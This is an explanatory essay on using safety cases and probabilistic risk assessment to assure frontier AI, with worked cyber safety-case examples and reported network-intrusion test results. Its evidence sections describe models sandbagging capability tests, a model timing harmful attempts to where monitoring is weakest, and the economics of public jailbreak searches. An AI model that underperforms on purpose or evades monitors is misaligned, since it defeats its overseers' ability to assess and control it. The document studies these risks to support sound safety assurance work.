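# Safety Cases and Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI: What Each Can and Cannot Establish

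## What are the two methods, and what question do they answer?

Safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment are two methods for deciding whether a system that could cause great harm is safe enough to use. The nuclear industry developed both in the 1960s and 1970s, and engineers have since applied them to oil platforms, chemical plants, railways and aircraft. Since about 2024, researchers and AI companies have been adapting them to the most capable AI systems.

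In all these settings, someone eventually has to decide whether to go ahead. A regulator decides whether to license a reactor, or a company's board decides whether to release an AI model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls these "go/no go" decisions and includes building, buying, licensing and deploying a system among them. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, a regulator's review of the British experience, accepts that absolute safety is probably possible only for a society that gives up hazardous activities. The questions are therefore how much risk remains, whether it is low enough, and how anyone could know.

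### The vocabulary, on a wet staircase

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as water on a staircase, an example from *ALARP "at a glance"*, which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote mainly for its own new staff. The *harm* is the injury itself, such as a bruise or a broken hip. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. If the caretaker locks the stairwell, the hazard is unchanged but the risk falls close to zero. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made the same point with the ocean, which is a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They also objected to the common habit of multiplying probability by severity to get a single figure. That figure might be the same for a bruise every month and a broken neck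 once in fifty years, though nobody would treat them alike.

Suppose the caretaker now mops the stairs, fits non-slip treads and puts up a handrail. The risk that somebody will still fall is the *residual risk*. There may also be a loose carpet rod that the caretaker, thinking about water, never looked for. *Completeness* is the question of whether the analysis includes every scenario that matters. It is hard to judge because you can't tell from a list of dangers what is missing from it.

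*Confidence* is how strongly someone is justified in believing a claim, here that the stairs are safe to use. *Assurance* is justified confidence that a system has a stated property. A caretaker who feels sure about the stairs but has not looked at them cannot provide assurance. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that any assurance case (the wider family to which safety cases belong) should give "justifiable confidence" in the truth of a claim.

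### An argument and an estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The developer or operator writes it and someone else reviews it. Buhl and colleagues treat a system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Every part of the argument has to support a top-level claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

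In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts answer three questions set out by Kaplan and Garrick: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Analysts give each scenario in which a system could cause harm its own row in a table, with its estimated probability and severity. They can then use the table to draw a curve that shows, for any amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

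A safety case for the staircase might be that it is safe for staff in ordinary shoes during office hours because the treads grip when wet and the caretaker inspects them every morning, with the inspection records included as evidence. A reader can challenge this by asking whether anyone inspects the stairs on Saturdays or whether anyone tested the treads wet. A PRA of the same stairs might yield estimates of one fall in 2,000 days and one serious injury in 40,000 (invented figures). A reader can compare those estimates with a limit or with the figures for the lift.

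A safety case can be persuasive without indicating how much risk remains. A PRA estimates that risk, but readers have no reason to believe the estimate until they have seen how it was calculated. In practice, though, the two methods can overlap. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for an AI system, and its objective treats the risk as unacceptable if the probability of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. Supporting that objective would require something like a PRA within the argument.

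### Where they came from

The safety case grew out of British nuclear licensing law. The 1957 fire at Windscale, in a reactor that produced plutonium, led to the country's first nuclear installations Act and its first nuclear inspectorate (Nuclear Engineering International). The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 replaced that early legislation and is still the main statute. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965. According to Wilkinson, the Act itself requires a licence, and a standard condition of the licence requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases only after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. The Ministry of Defence wrote them into its procurement standard in 1996, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan,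 Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six British industries.

PRA was developed largely in the United States. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the technique to fault trees, diagrams in which an engineer works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. NASA and aircraft manufacturers were using fault trees by 1971. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to use them to show the public how unlikely a meltdown was. They commissioned a study, published in 1975, which the NRC regards as the first full-scope use of PRA.

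The two methods had different audiences from the start. A British operator wrote a safety case for an inspector who could refuse a licence. American officials wanted probabilistic risk assessment to produce an accident frequency they could compare with those of other disasters, natural and man-made.

### Setting goals instead of prescribing methods

Safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets a goal and leaves the means to whoever creates the risk. Wilkinson quotes two old British rules that show how this differs from prescription. A prescriptive rule specifies the method, so an inspector can check whether the factory has followed it. Under the Power Press Regulations of 1965, for example, nobody could use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 contained a goal-setting rule: "Every dangerous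 part of machinery shall be securely fenced". The factory owner had to work out which parts were dangerous and what would make a fence secure.

When the law sets a goal without specifying the method, a safety case explains why the chosen method meets that goal. Sujan and colleagues report the usual criticisms of prescriptive rules, which are that they encourage bureaucratic box-filling by people who may not understand their own risks and hold back industries whose technology changes quickly. The second criticism is a large part of the appeal of safety cases for AI.

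Prescriptive regulation has a better record than its critics tend to allow. Wilkinson notes that the power press rules were widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents, though he doubts that anyone isolated the cause and suspects that active inspectors contributed a lot. He also points out that goal-setting produces rules of its own. Once the regulator accepts an offshore safety case, the operator's description of its controls becomes binding, and departing from it is an offence. He thinks this arrangement depends on a competent, independent regulator who can tell a good case from a bad one. Technical standards also help. Those for car electronics and aircraft software set how much assurance effort a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for the most advanced AI, so its developers have to decide for themselves how much is enough.

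British law sets the goal of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth, unlike in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE says that spending £1 million would obviously be disproportionate to spare five employees bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. It admits that there is no simple formula for cases between these extremes.

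Most workplaces never have to weigh each further safety measure against the risk it would remove, because following recognised good practice is normally enough. Where a technology is too new to have established good practice, the operator has to make that comparison from first principles. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021) describes the safety case as fundamental to showing that a nuclear site's operator has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE calls it an uncomfortable but inescapable thought that harm will sometimes occur even where the risk is ALARP.

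Feakins and colleagues would extend the ALARP principle to AI. They observe that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity term would seem infinite and the usual assessment would break down. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty because the developer may proceed once further risk reduction would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This does not seem to help by itself, because the developer must still estimate the size of the improvement, and if the harm is infinite, no sacrifice is disproportionate to reducing its probability, including never deploying at all. The developer can apply the rule only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a risk threshold above which deployment may not go ahead.

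### Why frontier AI strains both methods

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Their generality makes both methods harder to apply. A safety case holds for a given use in a given setting, but the setting in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is open-ended use by anyone with a free online account, which is legitimate to specify but excludes very little. Similarly, the list of scenarios in a PRA has to cover whatever a large and inventive public might attempt and whatever the system might do unasked.

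These systems are also opaque. Engineers can assess a power grid by mapping how its generators, transformers and breakers connect and combining the known failure rates of those parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why neural networks are harder to assess. Researchers who study their internal workings have not managed to divide them into components with their own failure rates. The paper proposes estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the data for finer estimates does not exist. Opacity also weakens safety cases. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have so far relied too heavily on tests of the finished model. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and not merely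 because test flights succeeded.

AI models also change quickly. A developer can alter a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller body of data) or replace it with a new release. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, as well as some additional training. Once progress has used up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Rapid change makes failure rates harder to estimate. An analyst estimating how often a turbine trips can count the trips at one plant over many years and add the experience of similar plants. A model that is soon replaced has only a short record, and it is uncertain how far that record applies to its successor.

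### The probability of harm and confidence in the analysis

Two caretakers each put the chance of a fall tomorrow at one in 2,000. One has kept an accident log for ten years, and the other started this morning and guessed. We can be more confident in the first estimate, even though both give the same probability of harm. Most of the difficulties with safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment involve keeping the probability of harm separate from how confident we can be in the estimate.

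Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster expects sun tomorrow, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty. The resulting 95 percent is a property of the forecasting process, not part of the forecast, and would apply equally to a forecast that was itself a probability. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright use this idea to define a case as reasoning, from assumptions and evidence, that supports a claim at a particular level of confidence.

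Kaplan and Garrick encountered this issue in PRA. Whenever analysts presented a risk curve, they wrote, someone would ask, "How confident are you in the curve?" The question slightly embarrassed Kaplan and Garrick because they already took probability to be a degree of belief, so it seemed to ask how confident they were in their confidence. They resolved this by separating two things that people call probability. Frequency is how often an event would occur if one could run the same system a great many times. Probability is how strongly the evidence supports a statement about that frequency. An analyst can then say, "I am 90 percent confident that this accident happens no more than once in 10,000 years of operation", where 90 percent is the probability and once in 10,000 years is the frequency.

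A developer can trade one quantity against the other. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a deployed system will be safe as

$$P_{dss} = f(P_c, P_{conf})$$

where $P_c$ is the probability of safety that the claim states and $P_{conf}$ is the confidence in the argument for it. They leave the function $f$ unspecified. A sweeping claim, that a system poses no cyber risk whatever, sets $P_c$ at 1 but is hard to support, so $P_{conf}$ is likely to be low. A modest claim, that the probability of damage above some sum is at most so many percent, gives up some $P_c$ and may gain a good deal of $P_{conf}$.

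An invented case shows how much the second quantity can matter. Say a developer claims that the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million per year, and a reviewer is 95 percent confident that the argument holds. Say also that if the argument fails, the true chance is one in a thousand. The reviewer's overall probability of catastrophe is then

$$0.95 \times 10^{-7} + 0.05 \times 10^{-3} \approx 5 \times 10^{-5}$$

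or about one in 20,000 per year, some 500 times the figure in the claim. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. If the developer sharpened the claim to one in a billion, the total would hardly move. It would fall only if the reviewer had grounds to raise the 95 percent, or if the developer could limit how bad things get when the argument fails.

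## How is a safety case put together?

A safety case has three basic parts. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the treads grip when wet". *Evidence* is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a slip test or the caretaker's inspection records. An *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one.

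The top-level claim is usually too broad to check directly, so the writer splits it into narrower subclaims, and splits those in turn, until the claims at the bottom are specific enough for evidence to settle. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a claim near the top might be that an AI system cannot give cyberattackers any *uplift*, meaning extra ability to cause harm, while one near the bottom might be that the system scored no higher than a junior security professional on a particular set of tests. The evidence can be a test score, a mathematical proof, an expert's opinion, a development log or an outside review.

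### Two notations

A missing step is easy to overlook in a long prose argument, so engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The *Claims, Arguments, Evidence* (CAE) notation is built from those three components. The writer can attach a *side-claim* to an argument to state what else must be true for that step to work.

*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which is set out in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), uses more symbols. A claim is a *goal*, a reference to evidence is a *solution*, and a *strategy* describes how smaller goals support a larger one. *Context* gives background, such as where and how people will use the system. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, part of the manual for a drawing tool, describes an *assumption* as a statement that the writer deliberately leaves without support. A *justification*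 gives the reason for a choice.

In GSN, the goal for the staircase might be that it is safe for staff, and the context might be ordinary shoes and office hours. The strategy might be to deal with slips and trips separately. The justification for that strategy could be that slips and trips account for every fall in the accident log, and an assumption could be that nobody carries furniture upstairs. The slip test is a solution. One kind of arrow connects a goal to whatever supports it, and another attaches the context, assumptions and justifications.

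The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* asks for each goal, assumption and justification to be a single statement that is true or false. "Tread grip" would not qualify as a goal because it doesn't claim anything.

Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because its diagrams are simpler for newcomers. Buhl and colleagues point out that "argument" means the link between a particular claim and its evidence in CAE, but the whole hierarchy of claims in GSN. It is unclear how much any notation helps with AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff co-wrote the cyber template, was unsure in 2024 how much structure was appropriate, and expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments.

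### The cyber template from top to bottom

The template sets out an *inability argument*, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. The template describes a hypothetical system, and a developer would fill in the details for a real one. The conclusion has become harder to defend as models have improved since 2024, but the argument has the same structure whether or not its conclusion is true.

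The top-level objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Goemans and colleagues don't define "unacceptable" numerically because they think attaching a number to today's test results would suggest more rigour than anyone can deliver. They also assume that someone else has already weighed the system's benefits in deciding how much risk is acceptable. The objective is split into claims about different kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the AI. The cyber claim, C1.1, is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

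C1.1 has two subclaims:

- **C2.1:** the system would not uplift attackers who use conventional methods in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- **C2.2:** the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The template measures uplift in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical background to a well-resourced nation state. An attacker gains uplift only by performing as well as someone in a higher tier.

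To support C2.1, the developer draws up *risk models*, each of which combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. Claim C3.1 covers a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure such as the water supply. The claim is that the system would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer must examine at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated capabilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to cause serious concern elsewhere.

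The developer tests C3.1 with *proxy tasks* because it can't have data analysts attack a real water company. These tasks are practical to run and should predict performance in a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. Each set has a threshold score that corresponds to an apprentice's ability.

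The developer then decides how to run the tasks. In a human uplift study, people of known skill attempt them with the AI's help. In an automated evaluation, the AI works as an agent, either alone or with occasional hints from a tester. Automated evaluations matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model. The claim at the bottom of the tree is that the system scored below the threshold in a given set-up, and the record of the test is the evidence for it.

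### What justifies each split

If a developer shows that a system is safe in three respects, concluding that it is safe overall requires a further claim that no other respects matter. Every step down the tree depends on a claim of this kind, and the template attaches one to each step.

| Step | What else has to be true | Support the template proposes |
|---|---|---|
| From overall risk to separate kinds of risk | The list includes every major kind, and the risks are still acceptable when combined | Outside assessments, standard hazard analyses |
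| From cyber risk to conventional and novel attacks | The two categories cover every attack that matters | None, because it is supposedly true by definition |
| From conventional attacks to risk models | The developer has chosen the right risk models | Risk modelling by outside authorities, or their review of the developer's own |
| From a risk model to proxy tasks | A system that fails the tasks would not give the attacker uplift | Trials with people of known skill, expert opinion |
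| From proxy tasks to test set-ups | The set-ups reflect the ways attackers would use the system | Expert opinion |
| From a test set-up to a score | The testers brought out the system's full ability | Records of the testing, further training on the tasks, independent review |

The first row contains two requirements, and the second is easy to overlook. Suppose the limit for all risks together is one chance in a million per year, and five kinds of risk each come to 0.9 in a million (invented figures). Each is below the limit, but the total is about 4.5 in a million.

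Goemans and colleagues regard the second row as logically true because they see conventional and novel attacks as opposites, but their definitions don't cover every attack. A conventional attack uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and a novel one uses methods that are currently unknown. A technique that researchers have published but no criminal has yet used fits neither definition. The developer could cover such techniques by defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional, but that would make C2.2 broader and harder to support.

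The fourth row needs the most practical work. To know what score matches an apprentice's ability, the developer has to find out how apprentices and non-experts perform without the AI. Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real criminals, or face the same constraints. Evaluators under commercial pressure may also choose tasks they expect the system to fail. The template records such objections in the diagram as *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

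### Deductive steps, inductive steps and false premises

A step in an argument is *deductive* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and *inductive* if its premises only make the conclusion probable or credible. Safety cases use both. Splitting a claim into parts can be deductive if the side-claim is strong enough, but moving from a test result to a claim about the world is inductive, because the result could always be unrepresentative. Barrett and colleagues consider a case logically sound if every deductive step is valid and every inductive step passes a threshold of probability or credibility fixed in advance.

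They illustrate a deductive step with an argument that they built beneath C2.2. The claim is that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Its three subclaims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. Suppose these take at most three days, three days and one day (invented figures). That adds up to seven, but the claim does not follow yet, because time could pass between one activity and the next. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the subclaims, $W$ is the side-claim and $D$ is the conclusion, the argument rests on the premise

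$$(A \land B \land C \land W) \rightarrow D$$

together with $A$, $B$, $C$ and $W$ themselves. The conclusion $D$ now follows by elementary logic.

This makes the argument valid, but validity depends only on its form. If the shutdown has to wait two days for an executive's approval, $W$ is false and the whole process takes nine days, but the diagram looks the same. The diagram is useful because a reviewer can see $W$ written down and ask who has to approve a shutdown.

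A false premise is harder to find when nobody has written it down. An AI system might let a criminal send a hundred times as many fraudulent emails, none of them better than before. The criminal has not moved up a tier, so there is no uplift under the template's definition. C2.1 and C2.2 could then both be true while cyber risk rose sharply and C1.1 was false. The unstated premise is that conventional attacks become more dangerous only when attackers become more skilled. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs to account for larger and more frequent attacks. Barrett and colleagues warn more generally about equivocation, in which an argument fails because a key term changes meaning partway through. A reader would make this mistake by taking "uplift" in its everyday sense at the top of this tree and in its technical sense lower down.

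Barrett and colleagues also sort defeaters by what they attack, which helps reviewers know where to look. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as signs that staff would ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as evaluators having picked tasks the system was bad at. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. For example, someone might agree that the system did badly at capture-the-flag exercises but deny that these predict anything about attacks on a water company.

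### The missing argument beneath C2.2

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object that the template supports C2.2, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, with evidence but no argument connecting the two. As evidence, the developer must show that it monitors the system's use and wider trends in cyberattacks, will revise the safety case if a new risk appears, and has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.

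The objection is weak as a point about notation. Astah lists a direct link from a goal to a solution among the connections GSN permits. Adelard, which sells software for drawing safety cases, says a GSN diagram is meant to show how goals break down until evidence can support them directly.

But a branch should end at a claim that evidence can settle, and C2.2 does not meet that standard, because monitoring can show at most that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond, not that no such attack will happen. Goemans and colleagues reason that since nobody can list attacks that nobody has thought of, the developer has to watch for them after release. That argument is about containing harm rather than the system's inability to cause it. It also works only if the developer can respond faster than the damage occurs. They list too slow a response as a defeater, along with developers'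 strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has released the model for anyone to download cannot take the copies offline.

In their expanded version, Barrett and colleagues sketch a possible version of the missing argument. Its premises are that the developer can take the system offline within seven days, and that no novel attack has caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. The conclusion is that an AI-enabled attack would not do so either. They stress that the details are hypothetical and that the argument is incomplete. For example, it considers only money. The historical figure also excludes losses before detection, and attacks that relied on human effort may be a poor guide to the speed of automated ones.

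Even if every step held, the argument would show only that losses from a novel attack would probably stay below $1 billion, which is a much weaker claim than C2.2, which allows no risk at all. Feakins and colleagues are therefore right about the substance. Without the intermediate steps, a reader could easily accept evidence for the weaker claim as support for the stronger one.

### A finished model or a whole life

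Feakins and colleagues, the York researchers, also think that AI safety cases mostly serve to justify releasing a finished model on the strength of its test results. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and they maintain it until the system is retired. A *through-life* safety case for AI would also cover earlier decisions, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data or adopt a design whose reasoning is harder to follow. The researchers add that AI researchers defend safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, but that this defence fails if they leave out the methods those industries rely on.

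This is a fair description of the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues wrote it to inform deployment decisions, and none of its main claims is about how the developer designed or trained the system. However, the plans for monitoring and revision extend beyond release.

That criticism is less fair to the proposals that came before and after the template. In their 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document. The developer sketches the argument during development, uses the sketch to decide what safeguards to build into the model, and keeps records that may later serve as evidence. After release, the developer checks whether the claims still hold. For example, if the case relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer tracks the share it actually refuses. The developer might also update the case when someone finds a new *jailbreak*,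 a way of getting round the model's safeguards.

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues' introduction to Hilton's longer 2025 paper, also describes a case that evolves throughout development. In one example, engineers consult the unfinished case while deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help with stealing from a bank. In another, someone posts a jailbreak on social media, and staff use the existing case to judge whether the current safeguards are enough.

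Feakins and colleagues consider both proposals too brief. They also object to Hilton's suggestion of a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. This matters when a developer first learns from the final tests that a model is dangerous. The developer can still add safeguards or withhold the model, but sketching the safety case before training would also have allowed it to change the training data.

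It is less clear how much assurance the early stages can provide. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases start from a precise specification and components whose behaviour engineers understand, so much of the argument can be deductive. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and often judge it by comparison with an existing system, which makes the reasoning more inductive. They add that a company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes, so it cannot assume its customers are using the version it assessed.

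The York researchers' own example has the same difficulty. In Feakins and colleagues' GSN diagram, the top goal is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this goal by hazardous event, including the release of information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and then by stage of the system's life. For the development stage, one piece of evidence is that filtering the training data reduced harmful outputs by "X%" compared with earlier models. The developer can measure that reduction only by testing a model after training it. Feakins and colleagues also do not say how large X must be for the filtering to count as a sufficient control.

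## What evidence can support a claim that an AI system is safe?

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four families of safety argument, one of which includes the inability argument in the cyber template. The paper illustrates them with reasons why a robber, who stands for an AI system, won't steal a diamond. In an *inability* argument, the robber is an infant who could not take the diamond even if nobody guarded it. In a *control* argument, the robber might be able to steal it if free, but outside restrictions, here a jail, prevent the theft. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the robber could take the diamond but does not steal. In a *deference* argument, the head of a security firm, who stands for a separate AI adviser, says the diamond is safe, and the owner has good reason to believe it.

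Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these families in roughly this order as systems became more powerful. They thought inability arguments could be strong and were nearly ready to use, but would eventually stop working. They reasoned that a system able to do half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

Developers support these arguments with six main kinds of evidence.

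| Evidence | What it measures | Inference it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What the system achieves on set tasks | It could not cause the harm, or help anyone else to |
| Human uplift trials | How much better people do with the system than without it | It would give real attackers little help |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | How much effort testers need to get past the safeguards | Real attackers would fail or give up |
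| Alignment assessments | How the system behaves when it has a chance to misbehave | It would behave as well in ordinary use |
| Interpretability | What happens inside the model as it works | Its good behaviour does not hide harmful reasoning |
| Deployment record | Harm and misbehaviour seen in actual use | Further use of the same kind will be about as safe |

### Why failing a test is weak evidence

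An inability argument claims that a system is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. A system that breaks into a practice network has that ability, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack it. The testers may have given it a poor prompt or too little time, or it may be *sandbagging*, which means underperforming on purpose. The argument depends on ruling out every other explanation for the failure.

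*Elicitation* means bringing out a system's full ability. Clymer and colleagues favour doing this with supervised fine-tuning, in which testers carry out the tasks themselves and then train the model to imitate them. A model that still fails after this training probably cannot do the task, at least not by the methods the testers demonstrated. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because that method strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward and has nothing to strengthen if the model never happens to find a solution.

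Supervised fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a model's abilities. The demonstrations may be too few or too alike, or the model may be able to succeed only by a method that no tester thought of. Fine-tuning should expose most sandbagging because it does not depend on the model's cooperation, but Clymer and colleagues allow that a sufficiently advanced system might resist it. They conclude that the conditions under which fine-tuning reliably reveals ability are poorly understood.

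They therefore recommend a *margin of safety*, which means showing that the model fails even easier versions of the dangerous task. The argument can then still hold despite some error in elicitation and some improvement in *scaffolding*, the software built around a model to help it plan and use tools.

Human uplift trials avoid some of the guesswork about how people would use the system, but small trials are imprecise. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, 4 of 20 volunteers complete a task without the AI and 6 of 20 complete it with the AI. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −17 to +37. This result is consistent with an assistant that provides no help and with one that nearly triples the success rate. These trials also measure how much the system helps a person, which matters less once a system can carry out the whole attack itself.

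### How inability arguments expire

The UK AI Security Institute tests models with The Last Ones, a practice attack on a small company network that has weak defences and a planted route in for models to find. In April 2026, the institute announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise. It then built harder *cyber ranges* (simulated networks). The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help.

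Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth), and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

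The conditions of the test limit what anyone can infer from it:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network.
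- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it offered fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

With the safeguards switched off, the result does not describe the models as the public uses them. But this is the right way to test an inability argument, because claim C2.1 in the cyber template is that the system would not uplift attackers even without safeguards. The lack of defenders and the models' head start matter more, because a security team might have caught the models, or they might have failed to get in from outside.

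Even so, the result removes a premise that an inability argument needs. If $T$ means that the system can do the proxy task and $H$ means that it can cause the harm, the argument has the form

$$\neg T \rightarrow \neg H, \qquad \neg T, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The models succeeded at this task, so it cannot support a claim that they are unable to attack a real network. Their success does not prove that they could attack one, because the test network was simulated. A developer who still wanted to claim inability would need a more realistic task that the models fail. In the next version of the range, the institute plans to test separately how models perform when they start outside the network and when they start with a foothold inside it.

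The template's hypothetical data analyst had up to $1,000 and several weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used about a sixth of that money and less than a day. The comparison is loose because the analyst's target was critical infrastructure, such as a water supply. But according to the institute, the models can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, so the analyst's skill would add little.

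GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is not good evidence of inability either. The institute notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, different prompts or more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). An inability argument can therefore stop holding without any change to the model, if somebody finds a better way to use it. More often, a developer trains a stronger model, and the argument for the old model does not apply to the new one.

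Zero Energy, a test of whether models can break into a network, took five months to design, build and secure. The head of the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time it was used. Both models now succeed every time and differ only in time and cost, so their success rates don't show how much harder a network they could break into. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Developers can measure a margin of safety only with tests that the system has not yet mastered, and building such a test now takes about as long as the gap between model generations.

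### What replaces inability

Once a system is capable of causing a harm, a developer has to argue that nobody will attempt it or that attempts will fail. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, divides the question in this way for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. The company assesses the model's alignment to judge whether it would attempt a harmful action, and its own monitoring and security to judge whether the attempt would succeed. In symbols,

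$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

The first factor provides little assurance against misuse by people, because somebody in a large enough group of users will try it. The argument therefore has to rest on safeguards and on restricting who gets access. For example, according to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access.

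The risk of harm that a model initiates depends on how likely the model is to attempt it and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The second probability is easy to underestimate. Suppose a developer stages attacks at random times and its monitors catch 95 percent of them (an invented figure). A model that chose its moment might act only where monitoring was weakest, so its attempts could succeed more often than the staged attacks did. The estimated probability of success has to be based on the attempts such a model would actually make.

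### How much effort goes into breaking the safeguards

Testers who red-team a safeguard can report how long it withstood them. To infer that it will also withstand attackers among the public, a developer has to assume that the testers were at least as skilled and persistent. Clymer and colleagues call a model a "pushover" if it behaves well while few people are trying to manipulate it but badly once many are.

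In a hypothetical example, 20 testers working 100 hours each spend 2,000 hours looking for jailbreaks. If the system has 100 million users and one in 10,000 of them spends five hours looking, those users spend 50,000 hours in total. They can also share what they find, so one successful jailbreak may be enough for all of them. Developers can slow this search by locking users out of their accounts for longer after each failed attempt.

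Attackers can get around account restrictions, though. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Resellers can undermine safeguards that depend on knowing who the customer is, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't go through the developer's account checks. A case built on safeguards must therefore also show that nobody can steal the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model.

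### Good behaviour in tests

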